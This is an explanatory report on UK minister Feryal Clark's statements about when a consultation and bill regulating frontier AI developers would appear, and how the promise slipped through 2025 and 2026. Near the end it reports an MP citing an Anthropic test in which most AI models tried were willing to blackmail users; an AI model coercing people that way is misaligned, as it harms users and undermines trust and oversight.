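# Feryal Clark's statements on the timing of UK AI legislation, and what became of the promised bill

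## What Labour promised on AI law, and what keeping the promise would require

Feryal Clark, the UK's junior minister for AI and digital government from July 2024 to September 2025, told MPs that the government would hold a public consultation on a law binding the developers of the most powerful AI models. By 6 December 2026, the government had published neither the consultation nor the bill.

The planned law is usually called "the AI bill", though no text of it has ever appeared. On 18 November 2026, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, which a handful of companies make. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that common international principles should come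 before national legislation. The government had set no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued that a domestic law could not slow down the most advanced AI, as Corbett (2026) reported in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

It is harder to prove that the consultation was never published, because no official notice would record that. The best evidence is *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a long statement on AI risk that Clark's successor, Kanishka Narayan, made to Parliament on 12 October 2026. He covered model testing, cyber defence, incident response and possible changes to a cyber security bill. He did not mention a consultation on frontier developers, past or planned, and he very probably would have if there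 had been one.

### The manifesto pledge

The promise goes back to Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 general election. In its chapter on the economy, *Kickstart economic growth*, Labour complains that regulators are ill-equipped for new technologies. It then commits in one sentence to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. LBC's *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants* (2024) highlighted both commitments on 13 June, three weeks before the vote.

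Labour largely kept the deepfake half of its promise. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which became law on 19 June 2025, made it an offence to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offence took effect in early 2026. The Act is slightly narrower than the manifesto pledge, which had no exception for consent, but few people would call the pledge broken for that reason. Ministers did this without a dedicated deepfake bill, by using a data bill that was already going through Parliament.

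The other half of the promise was vaguer. "Binding" rules out a voluntary code, and "handful" rules out a general law for everyone who builds or uses AI. Beyond that, the manifesto listed no duties and gave no regulator or date. Peter Kyle, soon to become science and technology secretary, had gone further before the election. He had promised to put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing and to legislate to make the leading AI companies release their safety data, according to the newsletter Transformer the day after the vote. The newsletter predicted that the eventual rules would resemble a formal version of the companies' existing voluntary commitments.

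### The King's Speech of July 2024

Each session of Parliament opens with a King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's list of planned laws. In the speech of 17 July 2024, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models.

That wording is unusual, since most of the speech's promises took the form "a Bill will be introduced" or "my Government will". "Seek to establish" commits the government to trying, and "appropriate" leaves open what the law would contain. The background notes matter more. The government publishes them alongside the speech, and they describe what each planned bill would do and where it would apply. The 2024 notes described about forty bills, none of them an AI bill.

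Ministers can still bring in a bill that is absent from the notes. But parliamentary time is scarce and a cabinet committee rations it. A listed bill has normally already secured a claim to time in the session, while an unlisted one still has to compete for it. Clark's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), had two other bills in the notes. The data bill reached Parliament within about three months and became the Act that carried the deepfake offence. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill took far longer, and Narayan described it in October 2026 as still making its way through the House of Lords. Since even a listed bill can take more than two years to pass, slowness alone is weak evidence that a government has dropped a plan, but the AI bill had a lower priority than either of these from the start.

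### What Kyle announced nine days later

The fullest account of the planned law is a written ministerial statement that Kyle made on 26 July 2024. Ministers use these statements to put announcements on Parliament's record without speaking in the chamber. As its title suggests, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Kyle, 2024) is mostly about economic growth and the appointment of the technology investor Matt Clifford to write a plan for it. It covers regulation at the end, in four short paragraphs.

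The promised bill would have applied only to the small number of developers of the most powerful models. It would have created no new rules for people and businesses that use AI, so a bank that used a chatbot to answer customers would have had no new duties. Kyle added that the focus would be on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today", which suggests that the bill might not have covered models already on sale in 2024.

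Users were spared because they already answer to regulators under data protection, equality and consumer law. Developers mostly do not. Two years later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the law still does not target those who create and shape the systems. Kyle's bill was meant to address that gap, at least for the largest companies.

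The statement also promised to put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. The institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, is the government body that tests frontier models. No Act of Parliament created it, so ministers can change its job or close it without asking Parliament. A statutory footing would have given it what Kyle called a permanent remit. That would not by itself give AISI the right to demand anything from companies, and Kyle did not say that it would get such a right. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in 2026 that AISI depends on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee access to a model before release or disclosure when something goes wrong. Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent weeks in talks with the companies and the US government to retain early access.

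Kyle's earlier promise about safety data does not appear in the statement. He may have been saving it for the consultation, or he may have dropped it.

The last sentence was "We will shortly launch a consultation on these legislative proposals", and Clark's later answers have to be read against it. It is much firmer than the King's Speech, which used "seek to" rather than "will", and "these legislative proposals" implies that proposals existed, at least in outline. Kyle said he wanted to hear from the AI industry, academics and civil society, but gave no date.

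A consultation would have had to settle questions including how to define "most powerful" and how to bind developers based abroad. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force a few days after Kyle's statement, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Britain could have copied that threshold or chosen another, and Kyle did not indicate which in his statement. Most of the developers in question have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted. A British law would have had to apply to some activity in the UK, such as the sale of a model, to bind them.

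### From pledge to law

A pledge like this usually becomes law in four steps. Officials and ministers first work out policy proposals. The government then consults on them, typically for two or three months, and publishes a response. Next, government lawyers draft a bill, and a minister introduces it in the Commons or the Lords. Finally, both Houses debate and amend the bill, and it becomes an Act when it receives royal assent. Companies may still have no new duties on that day, because many Acts take effect in stages and leave the detail to later regulations.

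Consultation is a custom more than a requirement. For most bills the government is free to skip it, and Labour could have kept its manifesto pledge without ever holding one. But Kyle promised one, and Clark went on promising it, so it counts as a commitment in its own right. Three tests follow:

1. Did the government publish a consultation on duties for the developers of the most powerful models? Private meetings with AI companies do not count, and neither does a consultation on some other AI question.
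2. Did the government introduce a bill containing such duties in either House?
3. Did either of these things happen within the time that ministers named?

Ministers' phrases about timing differ in how firmly they commit the government. Clark used "shortly", "in due course" and "later this year" at different points. "Later this year" sets a deadline, "in due course" sets none, and "shortly" falls somewhere between. The department's own record helps to show how long "shortly" should take. Less than five months after Kyle's statement, DSIT helped to publish a large consultation on AI and copyright, a subject on which it faced fierce opposition. If the department could do that in five months, a consultation it had promised "shortly" in July 2024 was overdue by early 2025, even on a generous reading of the word.

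A manifesto is a programme for a whole Parliament, and the current Parliament can last until the summer of 2029. So in December 2026 Labour had not kept its pledge to regulate frontier developers, but it still had time to do so. The promises about when a consultation would appear had much shorter deadlines.

### Clark's place in the chain of command

Clark was a parliamentary under-secretary of state, the lowest of the three main ranks of minister. She was not in the cabinet, but her boss, Kyle, was. Part of her job was to give written answers, which are published replies to MPs' written questions. Officials draft these answers and the minister approves them, so the wording is normally the department's agreed line rather than the minister's personal view.

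The convention of collective responsibility binds ministers to that line. Under the Ministerial Code, the prime minister's rulebook for members of the government, ministers may argue freely in private but must keep a united front once the government has reached a decision. A minister who cannot defend the decision in public is expected to resign. For example, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a DSIT minister of the same rank as Clark, repeated Kyle's Commons statement word for word in the House of Lords on the same day. The Commons version, UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), links to hers.

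Clark also did not control the timetable. She could press for a consultation inside the department, but publishing one on such a contentious subject requires agreement from other departments and Downing Street, and the cabinet committee that allocates parliamentary time decides when a bill is introduced. It would be unfair to blame her personally for the lack of a bill.

Her position does not excuse everything, because the same code requires ministers to give Parliament accurate and truthful information and to correct mistakes at the earliest opportunity. A junior minister who signs an answer saying that a consultation will come "shortly" is answerable for whether it was reasonable to tell MPs that on that date, even if someone else later delays the consultation.

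### Things that are not the AI bill

Two other pieces of parliamentary business are often confused with the promised law. The first is the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced in November 2023. It passed the Lords but died when the 2024 election ended the Parliament, and he reintroduced it in March 2025. It is a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by a parliamentarian who is not a minister, and such bills rarely become law without government support. It also differs in content from the law Labour promised. Holmes wanted a new AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and a requirement that businesses that develop, deploy or use AI appoint a responsible AI officer, whereas Kyle had promised to exempt users. The introduction of the Holmes bill therefore does not satisfy the second test.

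The other is the copyright consultation, which did take place, from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. It asked whether AI companies should be free to train models on copyrighted books, music and images unless the owners opt out. Ministers later considered joining copyright to the AI bill, which has added to the confusion. But the consultation did not propose safety duties for frontier developers or a statutory footing for AISI, so it is wrong to cite it as the one Clark promised.

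By late 2026, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could also be confused with the AI bill Labour had promised. On 19 October the government tabled an AI amendment to it, with a consultation with industry to follow, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported. The bill makes energy suppliers, water companies, healthcare bodies and other essential services meet stricter standards of cyber security, and it brings data centres and managed IT providers under the same regime, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It mainly targets organisations that an AI-enabled attack might hit, whereas Labour's pledge was about the companies that build the models.

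## What Feryal Clark told Parliament, answer by answer

As minister, Clark gave MPs at least 24 written answers about how the government meant to regulate AI. In 16 of them she referred to the planned law on frontier developers, and in eight of those she used one of the three timing phrases about the consultation. She gave no date for the bill itself in any of them. The table lists all 24 by the date of her reply, with Parliament's number for each question.

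| Date of answer | No. | What the MP asked about | What Clark said about timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2024 | 1049 | Cabinet discussions on AI legislation | Public consultation before legislation, no date |
| 14 October 2024 | 7272 | Promoting the safe use of AI | Law mentioned, no timing |
| 14 October 2024 | 7860 | When a consultation on an AI bill would appear | Consultation "shortly" |
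| 17 October 2024 | 8544 | Public confidence in AI safety | Consultation "shortly" |
| 19 November 2024 | 13477 | Legislation and the AI assurance market | Law mentioned, no timing |
| 15 January 2025 | 22249 | Legislating on AI safety and responsible use | Law mentioned, no timing |
| 16 January 2025 | 21804 | Steps to regulate AI | Law mentioned, no timing |
| 3 February 2025 | 26980 | Rules on ethics, workers and accountability | Law mentioned, no timing |
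| 7 March 2025 | 34396 | Copying the EU's AI Act | Law mentioned, no timing |
| 28 March 2025 | 41096 | Transparency rules for advanced AI | Consultation "in due course" |
| 31 March 2025 | 41098 | Regulatory powers for AISI | Consultation "in due course" |
| 12 June 2025 | 55554 | Setting up an AI regulator | Consultation "in due course" |
| 25 June 2025 | 60621 | Standards for testing AI systems | Consultation "in due course" |
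| 2 July 2025 | 62279 | Making AI systems disclose their data sources | Consultation "later this year" |
| 2 July 2025 | 62371 | Telling consumers that legal advice is AI-generated | Law not mentioned |
| 7 July 2025 | 63420 | Timetable for the consultation | Consultation "later this year" |
| 8 July 2025 | 63832 | Compulsory testing before release | Legislation will come, no date |
| 14 July 2025 | 66210 | How regulators have enabled AI innovation | Law not mentioned |
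| 16 July 2025 | 65795 | Discussions with sector regulators | Law not mentioned (referred the MP to 66210) |
| 18 July 2025 | 66533 | Regulating AI at the point of use and of development | Law not mentioned |
| 18 July 2025 | 66798 | Statutory powers for AISI | Law not mentioned |
| 22 July 2025 | 67611 | AI models trained on NHS data | Law not mentioned |
| 24 July 2025 | 68365 | Raising awareness of AI risks | Law not mentioned |
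| 1 September 2025 | 70176 | Creating an independent AI regulator | Law not mentioned |

Most of these MPs asked about something other than timing, which often explains why a reply gave no date. An MP who asks about AI-generated legal advice, for example, has no particular reason to hear about frontier developers. Only two of the 24 questions were about when the consultation would appear. Clark answered "shortly" to the first, in October 2024, and "later this year" to the second, in July 2025.

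### What each phrase commits a minister to

Parliament has no official definition of these phrases, so the fair test is how an ordinary listener would take them.

A minister who promises something "in due course" commits the government to doing it but leaves the date open, so nobody can show that the promise is late. The government breaks it only by abandoning the plan or by letting so much time pass that the plan has obviously lapsed. "Shortly" suggests that the work is nearly finished. Most people would take it to mean weeks or a few months, so the promise can become late even though it has no exact deadline. "Later this year" sets a deadline of 31 December.

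On 2 July 2025 Clark wrote that the government "will consult on proposals later this year". On 7 July she wrote that it "plans to publish a consultation later this year". The 2 July answer is the better one to hold the government to, even though the 7 July one replied to a direct question about the timetable, because it makes a promise rather than reporting an intention, which can honestly change later. Both set the same deadline, the only one in her answers that anyone can check against a calendar.

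Kyle used the word "shortly" on 26 July 2024, and Clark first used it in these answers on 14 October 2024. Clark's successor, Narayan, took up his post on 7 September 2025, according to UK Parliament's record of a committee hearing. That was 408 days after Kyle used the word and 328 days after Clark did, and it is hard to read "shortly" as covering even the shorter period.

The later promise had a better chance of being kept when Clark left office. On 7 July 2025, 177 days of the year remained. Clark was in office for 62 of them, which left Narayan 115 days to meet the deadline.

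### "Shortly", and a false start on copyright

Clark first answered a question about the planned law on 25 July 2024, the day before Kyle's statement. She wrote that ministers would consult publicly on the details before bringing legislation forward. She also wrote, "As set out in the King's Speech, we will establish appropriate legislation". This left out the speech's words "seek to", which made the speech sound firmer than it was. She made a similar change in October.

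On 8 October an MP asked when Kyle would publish a consultation on the merits of an AI bill. Clark replied on 14 October that the government would launch "a full public consultation shortly". She said industry, AI experts, academics and civil society would help to "hone our proposals", which ministers would then present to Parliament. Three days later she used "shortly" again in reply to a question about public confidence in AI.

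This was the department's line rather than a slip. In March 2025 Clark told an MP that policy officials reviewed all of DSIT's written answers. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) had already noted her recent use of "shortly" in November 2024, but thought it unclear whether a consultation would appear before the end of the year.

Clark was less careful when speaking about copyright. At the Labour Party conference in September 2024, she said she was "in the process of bringing forward legislation" to clarify the use of copyrighted material in AI training. Taylor Wessing reported that she suggested a consultation could start as early as October. She later clarified that the government was holding round tables with AI companies and the creative industries to try to settle their dispute. At the Times Tech Summit, she said ministers would resolve it by the end of the year, through either legislation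 or a change in policy, according to Pinsent Masons' *'Good news' as copyright and AI stand-off to end within months*. On 14 October, she told an MP that the government had not decided whether to legislate on copyright and text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large numbers of works.

The copyright consultation opened on 17 December, about two months later than Clark had suggested at the conference. The dispute continued into the new year, and in April 2025 she told MPs that the government was still reviewing the responses. Her conference remark concerned a different law, so it is poor evidence about the AI bill, but it suggests that she could be too optimistic about timing when speaking without an agreed text.

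### From "shortly" to "in due course"

Between 19 November 2024 and 7 March 2025, Clark answered five questions on AI law without mentioning timing. None of the five MPs had asked for a date. She also changed how she described the law, which is more revealing than the lack of a timing phrase.

In November an MP asked about AI assurance, the checking of AI systems. Clark replied on 19 November that the government still intended to put "binding requirements on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful systems. She used "binding" again on 15 January 2025, for the last time in these answers. The next day she wrote of "targeted requirements" on the same companies, a phrase she had also used in 2024.

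From 3 February, Clark stopped mentioning requirements on companies. She said instead that the government was "developing legislative proposals" that would let the UK "safely realise the benefits" of powerful AI. She cited the manifesto commitment on 7 March and again in July, so an MP could still infer that developers would have new duties.

Clark first used the phrase "in due course" on 28 March. She wrote that the government was "continuing to refine its proposals", which would "incentivise innovation and investment", and would then consult. In October she had presented the consultation as the way to hone the proposals, but now the refining came first, and she did not say what would have to happen before it was finished. An MP comparing the two answers would have had good reason to think the consultation was further away in March than in October.

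She used the phrase "in due course" in three more answers, on 31 March, 12 June and 25 June, each time about the consultation, not the bill. The consultation was supposed to come first, so the bill had to be further off still.

By June, Clark was also being vaguer about timing than her own department. Lord Vallance, the science minister, had told the Lords on 29 April that the consultation would come "later this year", according to the law firm RPC. When Clark adopted those words in July, she was repeating a timetable the department had already made public, so the change does not show that the work had advanced.

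### A deadline, then silence

Clark last referred to the bill in these answers on 8 July 2025. An MP had asked whether the government would make AI companies test their models before release. Clark replied that the government would "bring forward AI legislation" and deliver on its manifesto commitment. She did not say whether the legislation would make testing compulsory.

Six days later, on 14 July, she began using a different text, in which she called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and wrote that existing regulators should police most AI systems at the point of use. Under that approach, the medicines regulator might check an AI tool that helps doctors diagnose patients, while the company that built the underlying model would have no special duties. Clark repeated all or part of this text in four more answers, the last on 1 September, and in a fifth she referred the MP back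 to it.

Clark had been writing about regulation at the point of use since January, and had usually added a sentence or two about the planned law for the most powerful systems. From 14 July she left those sentences out. The new text does not contradict the promised law, because it refers only to "most AI systems" and frontier models had always been the exception.

Some of the omissions mean little, because her 14 July answer was to a question about how regulators had helped innovation and her 22 July answer was to one about models trained on NHS data. Better evidence comes from cases where MPs asked nearly the same question before and after the change. On 12 June, asked about the merits of establishing an AI regulator, Clark wrote that the government was developing legislative proposals for the most advanced systems and would consult on them. On 1 September, she answered a question about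 the merits of an independent AI regulator, and UK Parliament's record of her reply contains neither point. Another MP asked about regulating AI at the point of use and at the point of development. Clark's reply of 18 July addressed only the point of use, although the planned law was the government's main answer on development.

Vallance used the same text as Clark in a written answer on 14 July. The government had not announced that it was dropping the plan, and on 21 July Vallance told the Lords that it was preparing a consultation, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. Clark did not withdraw the words "later this year", but she stopped telling MPs about the consultation while her department said it was still working on it.

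Sarah Olney, the Liberal Democrat MP for Richmond Park, asked in a written question when Kyle planned to publish "a consultation on the regulation of frontier AI systems". She described the exchange in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further delayed* in September 2025, just after Kyle had left the department. The reply she quoted was about departments supporting regulators, and it did not give a date or mention a consultation.

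Olney did not name the minister who replied or say when. The two sentences she quoted exactly match the end of the text that Clark used on 14 and 18 July. By 1 September the department had changed "working proactively with regulators" to "working with regulators". The reply therefore probably dates from the second half of July, and it probably came from Clark, who was answering similar questions from other MPs at the time. If so, it is the hardest of her replies to defend, because it gave no date for the consultation, although on 7 July she had given a deadline to another MP who asked essentially the same thing.

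On 25 June 2025 Olney also asked in the Commons why the consultation that Kyle had promised "shortly" was delayed, citing reports that it would not appear until summer 2026. Clark was there and answered questions on online safety, AI in schools and animal testing, but the transcript on Parallel Parliament shows that Chris Bryant, the data protection and telecoms minister, took the questions on AI law. He told Olney that he had not heard her over the cheering for the shadow chancellor, and offered to write to her. Clark's statements to MPs about the bill covered here are therefore all written answers.

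### Whether she retreated on the AI Safety Institute

In November 2024, Taylor Wessing reported "mixed messages" about whether Clark and the government still meant to put AISI on a statutory footing, though it called the body the "AI Office".

Clark stood by the plan to give the AI Safety Institute a legal basis in her mid-October answers. On 14 October she wrote "We also intend to put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing", and on 17 October she wrote more firmly that the government's proposals "will place" it on one. The impression that she had retreated may have come from wording like that in her other answer of 14 October, which said only that the legislation would "strengthen the role" of the institute. Ministers can do that without giving it any legal protection.

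Clark later backed away from a statutory footing for AISI without announcing a change. The phrase "statutory footing" does not appear in any of her listed answers after 17 October 2024. On 15 January 2025 she wrote that the proposals would place AISI on a "permanent footing", which probably meant the same thing, since she was describing planned legislation. The next day she again wrote of strengthening its role. On 31 March, in reply to a question about giving AISI powers of oversight and enforcement, she wrote that the government was committed to "supporting and growing" it, which ministers could do by increasing its budget, without legislation.

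Finally, an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give AISI statutory powers. In her reply of 18 July, Clark used the new text about regulation at the point of use and did not mention the institute. She could have confirmed the legal basis Kyle had promised it and ruled out powers over companies, which he had never promised, or said that ministers had not yet decided.

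## Why no consultation or bill appeared while she was minister

Ministers never gave Parliament a full explanation for the delay. On the record, they said they were refining their proposals and, by July 2025, that rushing would produce bad law. Unnamed Labour and government sources told journalists that ministers had delayed because they did not want to get out of step with the Trump administration and, later, because they had decided to deal with copyright in the same bill.

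### The short bill

Labour first planned a small bill that would have made AI companies submit their large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to AISI for testing, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. Tech Monitor reported that Labour planned to introduce the bill soon after taking office.

At a Financial Times conference in November 2024, Kyle said that the UK would legislate the following year, within the current parliamentary session, according to Tech Monitor. He said the law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

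Kyle went further on 3 December, telling MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024) that he would leave the content of the voluntary code alone and was "merely putting it on to a statutory footing". He said nobody could go on television and justify leaving technology this powerful to a voluntary code. AISI would get long-term objectives in law, so that no minister, "including me", could play games with it. Companies would have had to keep promises they had already made, but Kyle did not tell the committee what would happen to a company that broke them.

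### The first slip

A week later the timetable was already slipping. Parallel Parliament's *Debates between Baroness McIntosh of Hudnall and Lord Holmes of Richmond* (2024) records that on 10 December Lord Holmes asked in the Lords whether peers would see the bill or the consultation before Christmas. Krupa (2024), in *UK AI legislation could slip into 2025, minister suggests*, reported the next day that Baroness Jones, the DSIT minister in the Lords, had suggested that the next steps "may be not this side of Santa".

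Krupa added that another minister had admitted at almost the same time that much of the documentation was ready and waiting only for "sufficient attention". If so, officials had done much of the work, and the delay that month was probably in getting senior ministers to make a decision.

The dates don't fit well with Donald Trump having caused the slip from 2024 to 2025 too. He did not take office until January 2025, and Kyle had already promised a bill for 2025 in the week of the US election, according to Makaryan (2024), in *Policy Highlights*. The government could have been nervous about Trump before he took office, but ordinary slowness explains the delay just as well.

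### The American explanation

In late February 2025 the Guardian reported a longer delay. According to City AM, three Labour sources had told the Guardian that the bill would not appear before the summer, because ministers were wary of discouraging investment in AI, particularly by American companies. Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) also gave summer as the earliest date, but added "if at all".

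Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* cites sources who disagreed about how far the work had got. One senior Labour figure said there were "no hard proposals" for the legislation, while another source suggested that a bill had been ready before Christmas but that ministers had been reluctant to introduce it. Both could be right if officials had drafted a bill that ministers never agreed to.

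Ministers neither confirmed nor denied the American explanation. On 11 February, about two weeks before the Guardian's story, the Labour MP Jon Pearce asked Lord Vallance, the science minister, whether Trump's repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI had affected the drafting. Vallance replied that there was "no Bill at the moment", only discussions about what one might look like, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). After the story appeared, a government spokesperson said ministers were refining their proposals and would consult "in due course".

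City AM, Computing and Lewis Silkin all relied on the Guardian's report, so they don't independently confirm it, but it is probably right about early 2025. Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit, where Vice-President JD Vance attacked heavy regulation. When Baroness Kramer asked in April which words the government had objected to, Vallance offered to write to her. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the science committee, publicly expressed worry about the Trump camp's influence, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*.

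### A bigger bill, at least a year away

On 7 June 2025 the Guardian reported that Kyle now intended to introduce a "comprehensive" bill covering both safety and copyright. It would have to wait for the next session of Parliament, which sources thought might open in May 2026. Lewis Silkin's *AI regulation update* (2025) attributed the news of the postponement to Kyle himself. But the only direct quotation in Tech Monitor's account came from an unnamed government source, who said of the bill, "we can use that vehicle to find a solution on copyright".

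If the report was accurate, ministers had given up on Kyle's promise of a bill in the current session and had made their own job much harder by adding copyright. The short bill concerned a few companies that had already accepted its main terms, whereas copyright had set the AI industry against musicians, authors and newspapers, and had caused a standoff with the Lords over the data bill. The same source said that work on copyright would begin "in earnest" only once the data bill had passed, which it did later that month. So almost a year after Kyle had promised to consult "shortly", ministers were only starting work on a large part of what the consultation would cover.

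The bill's new date did not, however, require a new date for the consultation. Consulting in the autumn of 2025 would have suited a bill planned for after May 2026, since it would have left several months to study the replies and draft the text. Ministers continued to give Parliament roughly this timetable.

### One department, several timetables

Vallance, Clark and Chris Bryant, the data protection and telecoms minister, all spoke for the same department in these months, but they could give MPs and peers quite different answers about when the consultation would come.

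| Date in 2025 | Minister | What the minister said about the consultation |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April | Vallance | It will start "later this year" |
| 5 June | Vallance | The government "hope to" launch it before the end of the year |
| 12 June | Clark | "In due course" |
| 25 June | Clark | "In due course" |
| 25 June | Bryant | No date, in reply to a question about the legislation itself |
| 2 July | Clark and Vallance | "Later this year" |
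| 7 July | Clark | The government "plans to" publish it later this year |
| 21 July | Vallance | The government is preparing it, no date |

Clark's statements usually lagged behind Vallance's. He told the Lords on 10 February that ministers were still refining their proposals and looked forward to engaging "in due course", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament. Clark used that phrase more than six weeks later. On 29 April he named a deadline, which she did not adopt for another 64 days, perhaps only because officials kept using an old text.

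Vallance wavered as well. He had said "will" in April, but by 5 June he was saying "hope to", according to the transcript on Westminster Brief, a website that republishes parliamentary records. In April he had also said that the government remained committed to bringing legislation forward, but in a written answer of 2 July he said only that it was "looking at the case for legislation". He was firmer about the consultation, promising in the same answer that the government "will launch a public consultation later this year".

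On 25 June, Bryant told the Commons that the government would introduce legislative proposals on AI "as soon as we have" them. This is hard to reconcile with Kyle's July 2024 statement, which promised to consult on "these legislative proposals" and so suggested that proposals already existed. Either Bryant meant a finished bill, or the government no longer considered the 2024 proposals current.

### The case for not rushing

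Vallance gave the fullest official defence of the delay on 21 July 2025, when Lord Holmes asked him when the consultation and the bill would appear. He said it would be "very wrong to try to rush this", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament. He argued that rushing the consultation would get the law wrong, and that taking care over it might give Britain the best AI regulation anywhere. He also said that AI was a global issue which the UK had to deal with alongside the US and the EU.

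There is a serious argument for taking time over a bill. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, pointed out that experts did not agree on which risks were most pressing or how best to test future systems. A law that specified today's tests could soon be out of date. Even copying a voluntary code into law takes some care, because companies can live with loose wording in a promise that nobody enforces, but a court needs to know which models the law covers and what counts as a breach.

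Kyle said in December 2024 that he would not change the AI safety code when it became law. Hersey (2024), in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*, reported this as a promise that developers would face no stricter conditions on safety testing. If ministers had wanted only to put the existing code into law, they could have consulted the public within months on a few narrow questions about definitions and enforcement. By July 2025 Vallance was talking about "a more widespread AI Bill". A wider bill does need more time, but ministers had chosen to widen it.

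His argument also failed to distinguish between passing a law and consulting on one. A bad law does harm because companies have to obey it until Parliament changes it, but a consultation commits the government to very little. Uncertainty about the science is a good reason to hold one early.

The need to work with other countries is a better reason for delay, though the delay would have no obvious end. In February Vallance had told MPs that it was "pretty pointless" for one country to have completely bespoke rules. The EU's rules on general-purpose models were due to take effect on 2 August 2025, while the Trump administration was dismantling its predecessor's AI safety measures, so Britain could not match both. If the government had waited for the EU and the US to agree, it might never have legislated. A law that made the companies' existing promises binding would also hardly have been bespoke.

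Vallance also argued that Britain already had AI laws. In a written answer on 23 June, he said AI was "not unregulated". When Lord Clement-Jones asked in July why the government was not moving faster, Vallance pointed to the Online Safety Act, the data Act and a policing bill. But in February, when a peer asked which areas of AI existing rules did not cover, he had named "frontier model control". None of the laws he cited in July was the one Labour had promised to fill that gap.

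### The critics

In the July debate, Viscount Colville said that Google and other companies had signed a voluntary agreement not to release frontier models without a safety card explaining how they had been tested, yet Google had released Gemini 2.5 in March 2025 without one. He asked whether this strengthened the case for putting safety testing into law. Vallance praised AISI's work with the companies but did not answer the question about the law. If Colville was right, Google had already broken the voluntary code that Kyle wanted to make binding, and a binding code might have prevented this.

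Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, told Vallance in February that the uncertainty was creating real problems for AI labs and their customers, and in April he asked again about the bill's scope and timing. If the Guardian's sources were right, the delay was meant partly to reassure investors, but it could also deter some of them.

In a September 2025 article for PoliticsHome, Sarah Olney, the Liberal Democrat MP whose written question had not produced a date, accused DSIT of failing to produce a bill, a consultation or straight answers. She noted that Kyle himself had warned that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic", and that Anthropic had found in a test that most of the AI models it tried were willing to blackmail their users. In her view, everyone involved knew that AISI should be put on a statutory footing and given the power to regulate. "Everyone" is an overstatement,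 because giving AISI the power to regulate goes beyond what Kyle had promised as minister.

Campaigners agreed with her about the delay. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* quoted Andrea Miotti, chief executive of ControlAI, which campaigns for binding limits on the most powerful AI, complaining that there was "still no bill in sight" more than a year into the government. It also cited YouGov polling in which nearly four in five Britons supported an AI regulator and 90 per cent wanted companies to get approval before training frontier models. These figures suggest that a bill would have been popular, but they don't show that many voters would punish a government for delaying one.

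The government does not appear to have replied publicly to Olney's article or to Miotti. That week Kyle gave a speech at Mansion House about using AI to cut red tape, with £2.7 million for regulators such as Ofgem and the Civil Aviation Authority to try it out.

### The September reshuffle

A few days after that speech, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, reshuffled his government. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as science and technology secretary, Kyle moved to the business department, and Narayan replaced Clark. Olney called Kendall's appointment a "unique opportunity" to deliver the bill. Kendall and Narayan inherited a promise to consult by the end of December and, if the June reports were right, a plan to delay the bill until after the next King's Speech.

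## What happened to the bill after she left office

When Clark left, the government had almost four months to publish the consultation on time. On 17 November 2025, with 44 days left, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who had his own AI bill, asked when the government would publish the consultation and when it would introduce a bill.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior minister in both DSIT and the business department, gave him neither date. She said the government did not "speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary Sessions" and that she could not confirm "the timing of any such Bill", according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). She promised to keep Parliament updated on the timing of "any consultations ahead of bringing forward any legislation".

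In July, Clark had written that the government "will consult on proposals later this year" and would "bring forward AI legislation". By saying "any", Lloyd suggested that there might be no consultation and no bill. She did not withdraw or mention Clark's deadline.

Ministers have a decent reason for refusing to discuss future bills. They are often still arguing about which ones to put in the next King's Speech, and by custom they don't reveal its contents in advance. But a government can publish a consultation on any day, and Lloyd gave the timing of a different one a few minutes later, when Viscount Camrose asked about the planned digital identity scheme. She told him that a public consultation would launch "in the coming few weeks".

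Lloyd gave a more informative answer about copyright. Peers and ministers were to start talks on AI and copyright the next day, and Lord Clement-Jones asked whether those talks would be meaningless without a bill in 2026. Lloyd replied that it would be premature to decide "the nature or timing of legislation" until the talks had finished. If ministers still meant to cover copyright and safety in one comprehensive bill, the rules for frontier developers now had to wait until the copyright dispute was settled.

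### The deadline passes

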